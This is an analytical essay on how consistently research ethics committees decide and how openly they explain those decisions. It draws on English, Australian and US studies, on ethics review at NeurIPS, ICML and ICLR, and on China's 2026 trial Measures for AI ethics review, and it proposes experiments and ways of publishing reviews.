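Angell, Sutton and colleagues (2006), in *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee decision-making*, compared three committees in the English Midlands that followed the same national guidance and operating procedures. Between February 2004 and February 2005, 18 real applications each went to all three committees. Only one committee's decision on each application counted, and the other two received it as an unlabelled dummy among their ordinary work. The committees could approve an application, reject it, ask for changes or more information, or declare it outside their remit.

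All three committees reached the same decision on 11 applications and disagreed on seven. One committee rejected a study that another wanted changed and the third considered outside its remit. Kappa was 0.286 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.73), so the data are compatible with anything from no agreement beyond chance to fairly good agreement.

The rarity of other decisions affects this value too. The committees asked for changes or information in 42 of their 54 decisions, so they would often have agreed by chance. Based on the table of decisions, pairs of committees agreed about 76% of the time (counting the single approval as a request for changes, as Angell and colleagues did). That is close to the 74% for NeurIPS ethics reviewers, though the questions and the range of possible answers differed.

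England's Health Research Authority, which coordinated 67 committees at the time, has run larger comparisons called Shared Ethical Debates. It sends one real application to many committees and compares their minutes. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed two of these exercises:

- Fifteen committees reviewed a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for urinary tract infections. Nine gave a provisional opinion, which asks for changes, and six rejected the trial.
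- Twenty committees reviewed a study of boxes that let babies sleep safely in their parents' bed. Fifteen gave a provisional opinion and five rejected it.

Two committees picked at random would have agreed on the herbal trial 49% of the time and on the sleep boxes 61% of the time. Their reasons varied even more. The committees raised 130 different themes about the herbal trial, but only eight came up in more than half of the committees. Trace and Kolstoe calculated that, on average, 23% of a committee's themes about the herbal trial were also themes for most of the others, compared with 35% for the sleep boxes.

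The committees had written guidance in the form of a template with ten areas to consider, from risks and benefits to informed consent. However, a committee that spots a real problem the others miss gets a lower score, so a low score partly reflects thoroughness. Many of the themes that committees did not share were also small points about wording. The committees also knew they were taking part in an exercise and could not question the researchers, which probably made them more likely to reject.

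A third comparison avoided these problems. Gale and colleagues sent 12 English committees the same application for a trial of feeding practices for premature babies during blood transfusions. The committees did not know that others had received it. The researchers answered questions and offered changes, but defended four features of the design, including opt-out consent, under which babies would take part unless their parents objected. Nine committees eventually approved the trial and three refused.

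All 12 committees had discussed opt-out consent, and the three that refused considered it ethically invalid even after hearing the researchers' case. This looks like a difference of values, or at least of interpretation, which defenders of local judgement would regard as legitimate. A rule stating whether trials of this kind may use opt-out consent could still have produced the same decision everywhere, but it would have overruled either the three committees or the nine.

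The wider literature fits this pattern. Trace and Kolstoe cite several earlier studies, including a 2011 systematic review by Abbott and Grady, to show that committees are fairly consistent in their final opinions but often not in their reasons. The review *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* concludes that American boards given identical protocols sometimes asked for incompatible revisions. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* found 61 publications on variation between committees, and several of the studies it covers reported that boards interpreted and applied the same guidelines differently.

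### Criteria that nobody applies and criteria that leave too much open

Written criteria have not produced more agreement, perhaps because committees do not use them or because the criteria are not specific enough to decide a case. These two explanations have different implications for AI conferences.

There is good evidence that committees leave existing guidance unused. *Reviewing code consistency is important*, by Trace and Kolstoe, looks back on more than 20 Shared Ethical Debates. In five of them, the administrator reported that no committee had explicitly referred to the authority's guidance, although specific guidance on the topics existed. The committees' decisions became more consistent over the years, but the reasons in their minutes still varied widely. Training, shared administration or experience could explain the greater consistency just as well as written guidance could.

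American boards also don't discuss some of their criteria. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises a study in which Lidz and colleagues documented 104 reviews by 20 panels. The panels asked for changes to the consent document in 88% of cases, but half of the reviews did not compare risks with benefits, which the Common Rule requires. For studies with more than minimal risk, 21% of reviews did not address how to reduce the risk. Some members may have checked these points silently, so the figures don't prove neglect. But if a panel never discusses a criterion, its members can't find out that they interpret it differently.

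An Australian exercise shows how much a criterion can leave undecided. Warren, McWhirter and Eckstein (2025) report in *Clinical Research Data Sharing Frameworks* how ethics committees handled a mock request to reuse data from a trial on premature babies. According to CT:IQ's *Ethics Review Body Benchmarking Activity Executive Summary*, the organisers invited all 188 Australian committees, and 18 completed a review. The organisers had randomly assigned each participant one of two versions of the request, which differed only in the consent form the families in the trial had signed.

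| Original consent form | Approve | Ask for changes | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let families agree to related research | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Did not mention later use | 0 | 10 | 2 |

All the committees worked under the same National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research. McWhirter and Eckstein quote some of the reviews in *Data Sharing for Secondary Research in Australia*. One committee thought privacy law irrelevant because the data were "deidentified", while another saw a clear risk that someone could recognise the families. One found a waiver of consent "well justified" under the National Statement, and another saw "no valid reasons" for it.

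The first of these disputes is largely factual. A rule defining when data count as anonymous, with a test reviewers could apply, would probably have settled it. The dispute over the waiver is harder because reviewers must weigh the value of the research against the families' control over their data.

Only 18 committees took part, all of them volunteers. Twelve of the 16 in one group returned a review, compared with six of the 16 in the other. CT:IQ says that outright approval was significantly less likely when the consent form was silent. But there were only two outright approvals, both in the smaller group, and that would happen by chance about 10% of the time if approval were unrelated to the form. The exercise is better evidence that committees read the same text differently than of how the consent form affected their decisions.

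Reviewers may also disagree because they are unsure what their task is. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* describes a small 2002 study of American committees that review animal experiments, whose members were unclear about what they should assess. Reviewers for AI conferences face the same problem when they don't know whether to judge only the conduct of a study or also its future uses.

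The evidence from medicine therefore shows that broad written criteria do not produce uniform decisions. Few of these committees had narrow criteria with stated thresholds, so the evidence does not show that such criteria would fail. There is also no comparison with similar medical committees that had no written criteria, which might have disagreed even more.

### How much disagreement clearer criteria could remove

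Clearer instructions at the flagging stage would remove many groundless flags but improve agreement only a little. In the duplicate experiment, 39 papers received a flag from only one committee. If 35% of those flags were groundless, matching the share of papers in which both ethics reviewers saw no issue, better instructions would remove about 14 of them. Kappa would rise only from 0.11 to about 0.18, because each committee would still miss most of the issues the other had found.

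Helping reviewers notice problems would do more to reduce disagreement. If each committee flagged 20 papers and ten of those papers were the same, kappa would be about 0.49. Criteria can help if they refer to facts that authors declare or software can detect, such as the use of a withdrawn dataset. Bengio and colleagues recommended a systematic search for common problems, so that papers with those problems would reach ethics review even if no reviewer flagged them. Longer lists of principles are unlikely to help as much when a reviewer is tired and has several papers to read.

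Ethics reviewers assigned the same paper disagree about a quarter of the time on whether it raises an issue. About a fifth of the public reviews raised policy matters, which a clear rule could mostly settle. For the rest, acceptance decisions offer a rough guide. Beygelzimer and colleagues cite Cortes and Lawrence, who analysed the 2014 NeurIPS experiment and attributed about half of the variance in recommendations to subjective opinion. If ethical judgements are at least as subjective, specific criteria might remove between a fifth and a half of the disagreements between ethics reviewers. This is a guess, because variance in scores is not the same as disagreement over a verdict, and nobody has measured how the disagreements are distributed across kinds of issue.

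The remainder would be a mixture of values and noise in unknown proportions. A survey from the duplicate experiment suggests that much of it is noise, at least for acceptance decisions. Area chairs and senior area chairs gave feedback on 99 of the 203 papers on which their committees had disagreed. In 48% of responses they called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement, in 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. These responses could be biased, because people who had worked hard on their reviews may have been more likely to answer, and respondents may have been reluctant to admit a mistake.

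More agreement would not necessarily mean better protection, since reviewers could agree perfectly by approving everything. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reported in 2023 that even for medical boards, the responsible agencies had not assessed how well reviews protect people, partly because no validated measures existed.

### A randomised trial of guidance

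The Australian organisers randomised the application and kept the guidance the same. To test whether missing standards cause disagreement, an experimenter would instead give reviewers different guidance on the same papers.

Several conferences could recruit ethics reviewers together and randomly assign them to three groups. The first would use only the existing code of ethics. The second would also receive specific criteria, with thresholds and worked examples, for a few common problems such as scraped personal data. The third would receive the existing code and an equally long training session on reading papers carefully. Without the third group, the experimenters could not tell whether the criteria had helped or whether any extra training would have made reviewers more attentive.

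The experimenters should choose the papers so that serious problems are not rare. They could use past ICLR submissions, which are public, taking half at random and half from those with signs of risk, such as data about people. No author's career would depend on the result. Every paper would go to two reviewers in each group, who would work alone and agree not to look up the earlier reviews.

The form should have separate questions on whether there is a problem, how serious it is and what the authors should do. Some of the security researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed preferred a simple flag and others found ethics too nuanced for a yes or no, but they agreed that numerical scores were the least useful format and that any rating needs a written reason. Three categories of severity with a text box would be a sensible compromise. Written reasons matter for the analysis because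 English committees often reached the same decision on different grounds.

The experiment would mainly measure how often two reviewers in the same group agree about the same paper. All groups would read the same papers, so differences in the number of real problems could not distort the comparison. Reviewers with the new criteria might still report more or fewer problems, so the experimenters should publish the full table of answers alongside kappa.

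A study would need about 260 papers, by the usual sample-size formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 74% to 84%. That means 1,560 reviews, or 312 reviewers with five papers each. NeurIPS had 105 ethics reviewers in 2021, so one conference would struggle to run the study alone. The exact number would depend on how much agreement varies between papers and between reviewers.

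Three additions would help to separate the causes:

- Some reviewers would read a few of the same papers again after several months. If they contradicted their own earlier verdicts, the difference would be noise and not a conflict of values.
- Pairs who disagreed would discuss the paper and then answer again. If both accepted the same facts and the same reading of the criterion but still reached different verdicts, values would be the likeliest explanation.
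- The experimenters would include papers with known defects, such as a withdrawn dataset, to check whether higher agreement came with more detected problems or fewer.

If agreement rose clearly in the group given specific criteria but hardly at all in the group given general training, missing standards would be a cause of disagreement. If both groups improved equally, conferences would do better to give reviewers training and time. If neither improved, the repeat readings and discussions would show whether conferences need more reviewers per paper, to average out noise, or a fair way to decide between conflicting values.

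Reviewers who know they are in an experiment may behave differently. In the English exercises, some committees seemed to overcompensate and others made surprisingly few comments. A conference could therefore follow up with a smaller live test. Like NeurIPS in 2021, it could use duplicate committees and announce in its call for papers that it runs experiments on its review process.

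## How much of an ethics review should be public

Researchers could study disagreement among NeurIPS reviewers only because the conference had published some of its ethics reviews and its counts of flags. A review body can publish its criteria without exposing anyone, but publishing its reasons for a rejection could embarrass a research team or show readers how to misuse the team's method.

### Criteria and procedure

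Reviewers often apply unwritten rules, which authors can't read and so can't follow. *Opening Closed Doors* (2018), by Holly Fernandez Lynch, cites an analysis of 32 research organisations, of which 31 had rules of thumb for paying participants but only 12 had written policies. In *No Encore for Encore* (2015), Narayanan and Zevenbergen discussed a range of internet studies. They knew of no computer science conference, among those that had published the studies, whose call for papers contained rules on what counts as ethical research.

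The main objection to publishing criteria is that authors will write whatever passes. This matters little when reviewers can check the relevant facts, because complying is then the easiest way to pass. It matters more for detection, because a team that knew the exact terms in NeurIPS's keyword searches could avoid them. A venue could announce that it runs such searches without publishing the terms.

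Venues can publish ethics criteria before adopting them. ACM CCS invited comments on a draft of its 2026 call for papers through GitHub. Hantke and colleagues have opened a wiki where security researchers can compare existing ethics policies and discuss new ones.

Publishing review procedures takes little effort and exposes almost nobody, yet junior security researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they had little insight into how ethics committees work. Some steps must stay confidential. In 2025, the NeurIPS program chairs reversed some decisions for reasons they could not disclose even to the area chair, including 11 cases in which a coauthor had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. The chairs could still make public that they had reversed decisions, and how many reversals were due to negligence, without naming a paper.

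### Who can read the reasons

The three largest machine learning conferences differ most in how they treat rejected papers. ICML began publishing the reviews of accepted papers in 2025, while ICLR publishes the reviews of all submissions, including rejected ones.

| Venue | Accepted papers | Rejected papers | Ethical concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Reviews public | Public only if authors opt in within two weeks and reveal their names | No public flag; authors of accepted papers decide whether to release the ethics review |
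| ICML 2026 | Reviews public | Public if authors opt in | Instructions don't specify whether answers to the ethics questions become public |
| ICLR | Reviews public | Reviews public | Flags visible in the reviews since 2022 |

NeurIPS has become less open about ethics reviews. In 2021, it published all ethics reviews of accepted papers. By 2024, it published them only at the author's discretion, "to minimize exposure risks", although the main reviews of accepted papers stayed public.

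NeurIPS doesn't spell out these risks, but one is that a public flag would cast suspicion on authors who had done nothing wrong. Of the 81 dataset papers that reviewers flagged in 2022, 50 had no apparent ethical issue, according to Luccioni and colleagues. This is a good reason not to label flagged papers, but a weaker reason to let authors withhold a review that confirmed a problem. If authors can choose, the public will mostly see mild reviews, because authors who receive them have the least to lose by releasing them.

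Luccioni and colleagues thought that publishing ethics reviews could attract unhelpful public engagement but had a clear educational benefit. In 2025, students on a University of Washington course wrote ethics reviews of about 300 words, using published reviews and the authors' replies as examples. They could later compare their work with the official NeurIPS reviews of the same papers.

Security researchers were divided when Hantke and colleagues proposed a short summary of the ethics discussion for each paper. Junior interviewees rated the idea 4.10 out of 5 on average and senior ones 3.70, a small gap between two groups of ten. One junior researcher saw no reason to keep the summaries private, since the reviewers had already done the work. The sceptics, mostly senior, worried about workload. One also worried about candour, because a committee may need to discuss researchers who knowingly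 broke a law in a minor way, and the interviewee was unsure that this discussion should be written down. A program chair added that reviewers sometimes want to raise a concern with the committee but not the authors, because they aren't sure it is a violation.

These are good arguments for keeping the discussion private, but not for withholding the conclusion. After the decision, a venue could publish a short statement of reasons that leaves out who said what. The CEN agreement similarly combines confidential discussion with written reasons.

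The danger of advertising harmful work is harder to deal with. Suppose a conference rejects the voice-cloning paper because the model can get past a bank's voice check. A public review that explained this would point criminals to the method, and the paper may already be online. The conference could withhold the technical detail until the bank has fixed its system, as security researchers do when they disclose a flaw. If no fix is possible, it could publish only the outcome and the criterion it applied.

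### Statements on contested papers

A few conferences have published a contested paper together with their own objections to it. The best-known case is the paper on Encore, a system for measuring web censorship. Website owners added a short piece of code to their pages that made each visitor's browser invisibly try to load material from a site that might be blocked and report the result to the researchers. Over seven months, the team collected measurements from 88,260 internet addresses in 170 countries, including China and Iran, without the visitors' consent.

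The committee of SIGCOMM 2015, a leading networking conference, accepted the paper after a heated debate but put a statement at the top, which Narayanan and Zevenbergen call unprecedented. Its public review gave three objections:

- Advertising trackers also make browsers contact other sites, but those requests at least notionally reflect what the user intended, and Encore's did not.
- Users could face repercussions for requesting censored pages if they lived under a regime without due process.
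- Most people for whom censorship is a problem would probably have refused consent.

Because the committee gave its reasons, others could examine them. Narayanan and Zevenbergen reached a milder verdict in their own analysis. They found significant benefits and some potential harms that the team could reduce, though they thought the project could have been more transparent. If the committee had accepted or rejected the paper without explanation, Narayanan and Zevenbergen would have had to guess its objections.

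NDSS, one of the four leading security conferences, did the same in 2021 with a paper on tracking people through favicons, the small icons that browsers store for each website.

The security researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed disagreed about publishing papers with a statement of ethical concerns. One senior researcher said the aim was to show "how the decision came to be", and a program chair saw the statement as a warning to others. Another program chair objected that it puts a stigma on the first page. Others thought that publishing such a paper sets a bad precedent, and that readers miss the warning because the preprint often circulates without it. Hantke and colleagues consider the effect of the practice unclear, and add that researchers may conclude they can break ethical rules if their results are interesting enough.

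The stigma and the warning are hard to separate, since a statement that did the authors no harm would deter nobody. Conferences could make the statement fairer by printing the authors' reply beside it. To partly address the problem with preprints, a conference can host the statement on its own page for the paper and ask the authors to include it in every version they post, although it has little power over copies already online.

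### The argument over opening IRB decisions

Institutional review boards (IRBs) have faced questions about how much to make public for longer than AI ethics reviewers have. *Calls for IRB transparency in a closed door system* quotes Lynch, who describes IRBs as "closed-door, relatively secretive bodies" by default. US regulations permit this, although the boards' decisions affect participants, researchers and the public.

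Lynch argues that openness would make boards more accountable and consistent, improve their decisions and let researchers study them. The claim about better decisions rests partly on a comparison with courts. Lynch cites legal scholars who argue that judges often discover weaknesses in their reasons when they have to write them down, and who found that many unpublished American opinions lacked basics such as a rationale. The comparison is suggestive, but judges may also leave opinions unpublished because the cases are routine. In a later paper, *Inclusive, engaged, and accountable institutional review boards*, Lynch and Anderson argue that because boards apply subjective standards, they should at least give defensible justifications and answer to the public.

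The usual objection to publishing reviews is confidentiality, since a research proposal may contain trade secrets or an idea that a rival could copy. Lynch accepts this limit and asks boards to share as much as they can within it. Maryland already requires boards to provide their final minutes within 30 days to anyone who asks to inspect them, with confidential or privileged material removed. Boards could also publish cases after a delay, when secrecy may matter less.

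Board members may also fear that candid records will be used against them in court. In the early 2000s, American lawyers filed suits over clinical trials, and some of these suits named individual board members. Lynch notes that a single lawyer led many of them and that the expected wave of litigation never came, partly because the regulations give private individuals no right to sue. Some courts have ruled that litigants cannot demand a board's records. It is unclear whether that protection would still apply if boards published the same records voluntarily.

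An ethics board can share information with the people who need it without making it public. Lynch's taxonomy separates what a board discloses from whom it tells, and one American rule shows why this is useful. If a board refuses to approve emergency research on patients who cannot consent, it must promptly give its findings to the researcher and the sponsor. The sponsor must then inform the FDA, its other researchers on similar trials, and the other boards reviewing those trials. The public may not be told, but the sponsor cannot take the study to a board that doesn't know about the refusal. Nishi and colleagues propose confidential disclosure of earlier ethics flags for AI conferences, which would work in a similar way.

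### Anonymised cases as precedent

Program committees form and disband every year, so they have no institutional memory, as Narayanan and Zevenbergen point out. A file of past cases would give them that memory. One security researcher suggested a database of real studies linked to specific ethics policies. In New Zealand, Tolich and Tumilty have built a prototype repository of ethics applications, and China plans a case database.

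A reviewer with a new paper would first write down a provisional view, then search for cases with similar facts. If one matched, the reviewer would either follow it or explain which fact made the new paper different. That explanation would become part of the next record, so the criteria would gradually become more precise. A record of the invented decision on the voice-cloning paper could have six fields:

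| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Facts | The team trained a generative model on public recordings of identifiable people without asking them. Some recordings concerned health. The team planned to release the data. |
| Criterion | Scraped personal data: sensitive material and ease of identification |
| Decision | Accept on terms |
| Reasons | The team needed scraped data but not the health recordings. Copies would have stayed online after a speaker deleted the original. |
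| Dissent | One reviewer would have rejected the paper because the model may reproduce people in the training data. |
| Date and later use | 2026, first edition of the criteria; no later panel has departed from it |

The reviewer should form a view before searching because of Condorcet's jury theorem, which Lynch mentions. If boards judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more reliable than any single board. If three boards are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 78% of the time. If two of them copy the first, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and their agreement adds no evidence. Independence doesn't help if the boards are usually wrong. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time.

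Anonymity is difficult in a small field. Hantke and colleagues left interviewee numbers off their quotations because so few people have chaired the leading security conferences. The record above omits the size of the dataset and even that the model clones voices, but a specialist might still recognise the paper. Removing more detail would protect the team better, but later reviewers need such details to judge whether their own case is similar. For very distinctive papers, venues could publish a line or two and share the full record only with one another's ethics chairs.

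### Yearly figures

Aggregate results carry little risk for authors, yet NeurIPS has published less and less about them as the number of flags has grown.

| Year | Flagged papers | Share of submissions | Other ethics results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 265 (main track) | 2.9% | Areas of concern, reviewer disagreement, conditional acceptances and rejections |
| 2022 | 500, later given as 474 | 4.37% (of the later count) | Groundless flags; severity of problems in dataset papers |
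| 2023 | 502 | 3.77% | Areas of concern |
| 2024 | 958 | 5.48% | None |
| 2025 | Not given | Not given | None |

The 2021 account of ethics review at NeurIPS is still the most informative. Bengio and colleagues reported that the conference conditionally accepted eight main-track papers on ethical grounds, that all eight met the conditions and were eventually accepted, and that authors replied to 31% of the ethics reviews. The 2024 fact sheet has one line on ethics review, giving the number of flags and of ethics reviewers (377), with no explanation of why flags had nearly doubled in a year. The 2025 fact sheet gives only the number of ethics reviewers (641), and the program chairs' long account of that year's review has no ethics figures.

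ICLR and ACL have each occasionally disclosed figures. ICLR has less need to publish counts because its reviews are public and anyone can count the ethics flags in them.

Publishing detailed figures helps readers catch misleading ones. In 2023, NeurIPS reported that the share of flagged main-track papers with concerns about discrimination, bias or fairness had nearly tripled, from 13.0% to 33.7%. But the 2023 count was 122 of 395 flagged papers, or 30.9%. The organisers seem to have divided by 362, the previous year's total. In 2022, reviewers had also named no area for 80 papers and chosen "I don't know" for 38, while the 2023 form required them to name at least one area. This change probably accounts for part of the increase. Readers can spot both problems only because NeurIPS published the raw counts and described the change to the form.

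Washburn (2018) describes how the University of Nebraska–Lincoln put its IRB's workload and median review times online. These figures measure how fast a board works, but not whether it protects anyone. A conference could publish a yearly table with the number of flags, confirmed problems, required changes and rejections on ethical grounds in each area. Organisers already need most of these numbers to run the process, so the extra work should be small.

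### What private rejections hide

Even a complete yearly table would not show how authors responded to an objection. Suppose reviewers flag 100 papers over privacy. Twenty teams fix the problem and are accepted, while the other 80 change nothing and are rejected. Someone who can read only the reviews of accepted papers will see a fix after every flag, and may conclude that authors always fix the problems reviewers flag.

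Opt-in release doesn't solve this problem. At NeurIPS, researchers whose paper is rejected must reveal their names to make it public, often while they are preparing to submit it elsewhere. Those who received a serious ethical objection have the least reason to opt in.

Private rejections make several kinds of research nearly impossible for outsiders. They can't follow flagged papers to their next venue the way the ICLR study did, or check how often one conference accepts a study that another rejects on ethical grounds. They also can't test whether reviewers treat the same problem more harshly when the authors come from a particular country. Outsiders can't tell how often ethics decided the outcome either, because NeurIPS rejects about three quarters of its submissions anyway.

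Venues could allow some of this research without publishing rejected papers. NeurIPS already runs experiments on its review process with IRB approval and reports the results. It could let an outside team read the ethics reviews of rejected papers in confidence and publish only totals, if it told authors before they submitted. Other researchers could not check the team's classifications, so the venue should have a second team independently classify a sample.

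## Who could make a standard recognised

NeurIPS could let outside researchers study the ethics reviews of its rejected papers, but nobody can require it to. Each conference writes its own rules, applies them and judges whether it has followed them. For a standard to become recognised, several bodies would have to adopt it, someone other than the reviewers would have to check whether they follow it, and breaking it would have to carry a consequence. Governments, standards bodies, accreditors, funders and groups of conferences could each help meet these conditions.

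Either researchers or the reviewing body can ignore a standard, and most routes to recognition deal better with one kind of breach than the other.

| Route | Who adopts | Who checks | If researchers breach it | If the reviewing body breaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | A government, for everyone in its territory | Regulators | Suspension of the work, legal penalties | Legal penalties |
| Standards body | Any organisation that chooses to | Nobody, unless the organisation pays for an audit | Nothing directly | Loss of a certificate, if it had one |
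| Accreditation | Institutions that apply | Visiting peers | The institution deals with it | Loss of accreditation |
| Funder | The funder, for its grant holders | Experts the funder appoints | Less money or none | Little, since the funder runs the review |
| Agreement among conferences | Conferences or the societies that own them | Each conference or a joint body | Rejection of the paper | Criticism from the other conferences |

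### China makes review a legal duty

In early April 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and nine other state and scientific bodies issued trial Measures on the ethics review of AI research, which took effect immediately. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an unofficial English translation of all 37 articles.

The Measures apply to AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Unlike the US Common Rule, they cover work that involves no human subjects and no government money. If the voice-cloning team worked in Shanghai, it would have to explain where its recordings came from, how it obtained them and who was expected to use the model. It would also need a risk assessment and an emergency plan. According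 to Geopolitechs, the team would have to apply before starting the project.

Article 9 seems to require only some organisations developing AI to set up an ethics committee, although Geopolitechs writes that every university, research institute and company developing AI must do so. The article refers to an earlier regulation on science in general, the *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), or trial measures for science and technology ethics review. Under that regulation, an organisation working in AI, medicine or the life sciences must have a committee if its research touches on ethically sensitive fields. Other organisations can decide for themselves.

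An organisation without a suitable committee must send its projects to a service centre, which local authorities or ministries can set up at an existing institution. Centres may also train and advise researchers, but they cannot do both the first review and the re-examination of the same project.

A committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law, and at least five members must attend a review meeting. Article 15 gives them six subjects to focus on:

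- Human well-being: Does the research have scientific and social value, and are its risks reasonable in relation to its benefits?
- Fairness: Are the choice of training data and the design of the system reasonable, and has the team tried to prevent bias, discrimination and exploitation by algorithms?
- Control: Can the system withstand extreme conditions and interference, can users intervene, and are there plans for monitoring and emergencies?
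- Transparency: Has the team reasonably disclosed the system's purpose, logic and risks, and taken effective steps to make it explainable?
- Accountability: Do logs make it possible to trace the data, algorithms and models at every stage, and are the staff qualified?
- Privacy: Has the team done enough to protect private data when collecting, storing, processing and using it?

These questions cover downstream harms that American review boards leave out, such as fraud with a cloned voice. But they include no test for what counts as "reasonable" or "sufficient". A US board must find that a study meets every applicable requirement, whereas a Chinese committee only has to focus on the six subjects. The Chinese committee could therefore approve a model that was hard to explain if it thought the benefits were large. The privacy question covers data collection but does not mention consent, so two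 committees could disagree about the scraped recordings, just as two NeurIPS reviewers could.

The 2025 draft of the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* included respect for intellectual property among its general principles. The final version drops that principle and adds privacy and security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the draft and is still translating the final text.

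Chinese experts have also noticed the missing thresholds. In late November 2026, the economist Jiang Xiaojuan told the founding conference of the China Science and Technology Ethics Society that the field has consensus but lacks action. Liu Yin (2026), in *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理*, reports Jiang's explanation that ethical demands are hard to put into practice because they come with principles but no concrete yardsticks. An explainer in China Electronics News (中国电子报) likewise lists incomplete standards and a shortage of governance tools among the problems companies face that the Measures are meant to address.

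### Decisions, appeals and recognition between institutions

The Measures are much more precise about procedure. A committee has 30 days from accepting an application to approve it, approve it after changes or refuse it. It can extend the deadline in complex cases but must specify by how long. If it wants changes or refuses, it has to suggest changes or state its reasons.

Applicants who disagree have three working days to appeal, which leaves little time to gather new evidence. The appeal goes back to the same committee or centre, so the people who made any mistake have to recognise it themselves. If the grounds are sufficient, the committee or centre must decide again within seven working days, which is far quicker than waiting a year to resubmit to NeurIPS.

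Two members can review a project alone if its risks are no greater than those of daily life. If either has doubts or they disagree, the case moves to the full committee. Approved projects normally come up for review again at least once a year, and the committee can suspend or end them if the risks have changed.

Under China's 2023 regulation, reviewing bodies should publish their review system and procedures, with special handling for state secrets, trade secrets and sensitive matters. No AI conference faces such a general duty of procedural transparency. The 2026 Measures do not extend this duty to the reasons for decisions. Committees file annual reports on a national platform, and ministries share the registration data with one another. An official could use these records to check a committee's work, but the Measures give outside researchers no right to see them.

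Article 18 allows mutual recognition on joint projects, meaning that one institution may accept another's review. Two universities building a voice model together could therefore rely on one committee's decision or hold two reviews. The article refers to "review results" but does not specify whether a partner that accepts approvals must also accept refusals.

The value of recognition depends on the quality of the committee doing the review. Liu Junrong, a medical ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, says that committees' competence is uneven and that members often need outside advisers on new technologies. In an interview published by Zhang Fan (2026) in *AI与伦理*, Liu supports mutual recognition as a way to save time while preserving quality, but warns that it does not mean skipping review. Liu was speaking about medicine. AI committees have had less time to build up experience, so the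 risk of accepting a poor review is probably greater.

### When the state re-examines a decision

Three kinds of work need a second review by experts whom the government convenes:

- systems that integrate humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion, mobilise people or shape social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

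The organisation's own committee or a service centre reviews the project first. State-owned companies under the central government, and institutions directly under central bodies, then apply to the relevant ministry, while others apply to their provincial authority. The government's experts have 30 days to judge whether the first opinion followed the rules and was reasonable. Under the Measures, the committee formally makes the final decision on the basis of the experts' opinion, but it would probably not approve a project they had rejected. Follow-up reviews take place at least every six months in most cases.

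In *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China, compares the list with the high-risk categories in the European Union's AI Act. It notes that the Chinese categories are broader and only trigger an extra procedure, without formally classifying systems by risk.

A potentially large exemption applies to projects that already fall under China's registration or approval rules for recommendation algorithms, generative AI or "deep synthesis" (AI-generated media). If those rules include ethical requirements, the project may not need re-examination. A company launching a public voice-cloning service might qualify. A university team that only wanted to publish a paper might have no registration to rely on, and could face more scrutiny than the company.

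The Measures contain no penalties of their own. Violations, including those by people doing the ethics work, fall under other rules, such as the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Regulators therefore have strong powers if a team leaks private recordings, but it is less clear what happens to a committee that takes 50 days over a decision or gives no reasons.

### Public order as an ethical concern

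CSET describes the draft as requiring committees to confirm that technology does not "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". That wording is CSET's and does not appear in the Geopolitechs translation of the final Measures, but the reading is plausible. Researchers must comply with China's constitution, which since 2018 has described the Party's leadership as the defining feature of Chinese socialism. Projects that pose risks to "public order" come under review, although public order is not among the six subjects of Article 15. Work on public opinion and social mobilisation also goes to experts chosen by the state, under the second category on the re-examination list.

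Concern about systems that manipulate opinion is legitimate, and a democratic government could share it, but the same clause covers tools that expose lies as well as tools that spread them. If a Chinese team wanted to repeat the Encore study and measure which websites the state blocks, a committee could refuse because the measurements might endanger the people whose browsers made them, which was the SIGCOMM committee's concern. It could also refuse because the results would embarrass the government. If only the applicants receive the reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the refusal was ethical or political.

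The Common Rule keeps American boards from considering long-range effects, which also makes it harder for a government to use the boards to suppress research whose conclusions it dislikes. A law that brought social effects into ethics review would need to include strong protections for reviewers' independence. The Chinese Measures call for committees to work independently, but the government supervises them, organises the second review and can change the list of projects that need one.

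### The pilot that ended in November

MIIT announced a pilot of the new system in May 2026. According to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), it began in province-level regions that already had national AI pilot zones. Each region nominated one or two cities.

SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* sets out the program's targets for 1 June to 30 November. Participants were to develop more than five standards, build a database of ethics risk cases and create technical tools. Cities would review real projects using existing guidelines on AI risk assessment and generative AI, then turn whatever worked into formal standards. Provincial authorities had to conduct at least three expert reviews, partly to help update the list of high-risk work.

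It is sensible to collect cases before writing the rules of a standard. A case database could also provide the thresholds that Article 15 lacks, if its entries record why a committee thought a measure was sufficient. But three reviews are too few to show whether experts would agree with one another. The ministry also promised recognition, favourable policies and funding to regions that performed well. Cities were to submit their own summary reports for evaluation, so they had more reason to report successes than failed reviews.

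MIIT had published no results by early December 2026, only days after the pilot ended. The latest official account came in August, when vice minister Xin Guobin told a press conference that multiple cities were being organised to carry out ethics reviews. Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) reports the remark but gives no number of reviews or outcomes. The nearly 200 standards in the headline cover AI in general.

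The Measures are public and dated, and an inspector could check most of the procedure. But they are a trial, their list of high-risk work can change at any time, and their substantive criteria are hard to check. Many institutions will follow them, but only within one country and because the law requires it. A government can make a standard binding much faster than it can get independent bodies elsewhere to recognise it.

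### What standards bodies can offer

A standards body can maintain a standard for years, publish dated editions and consult people from many countries, but it usually has no power to make anyone use it.

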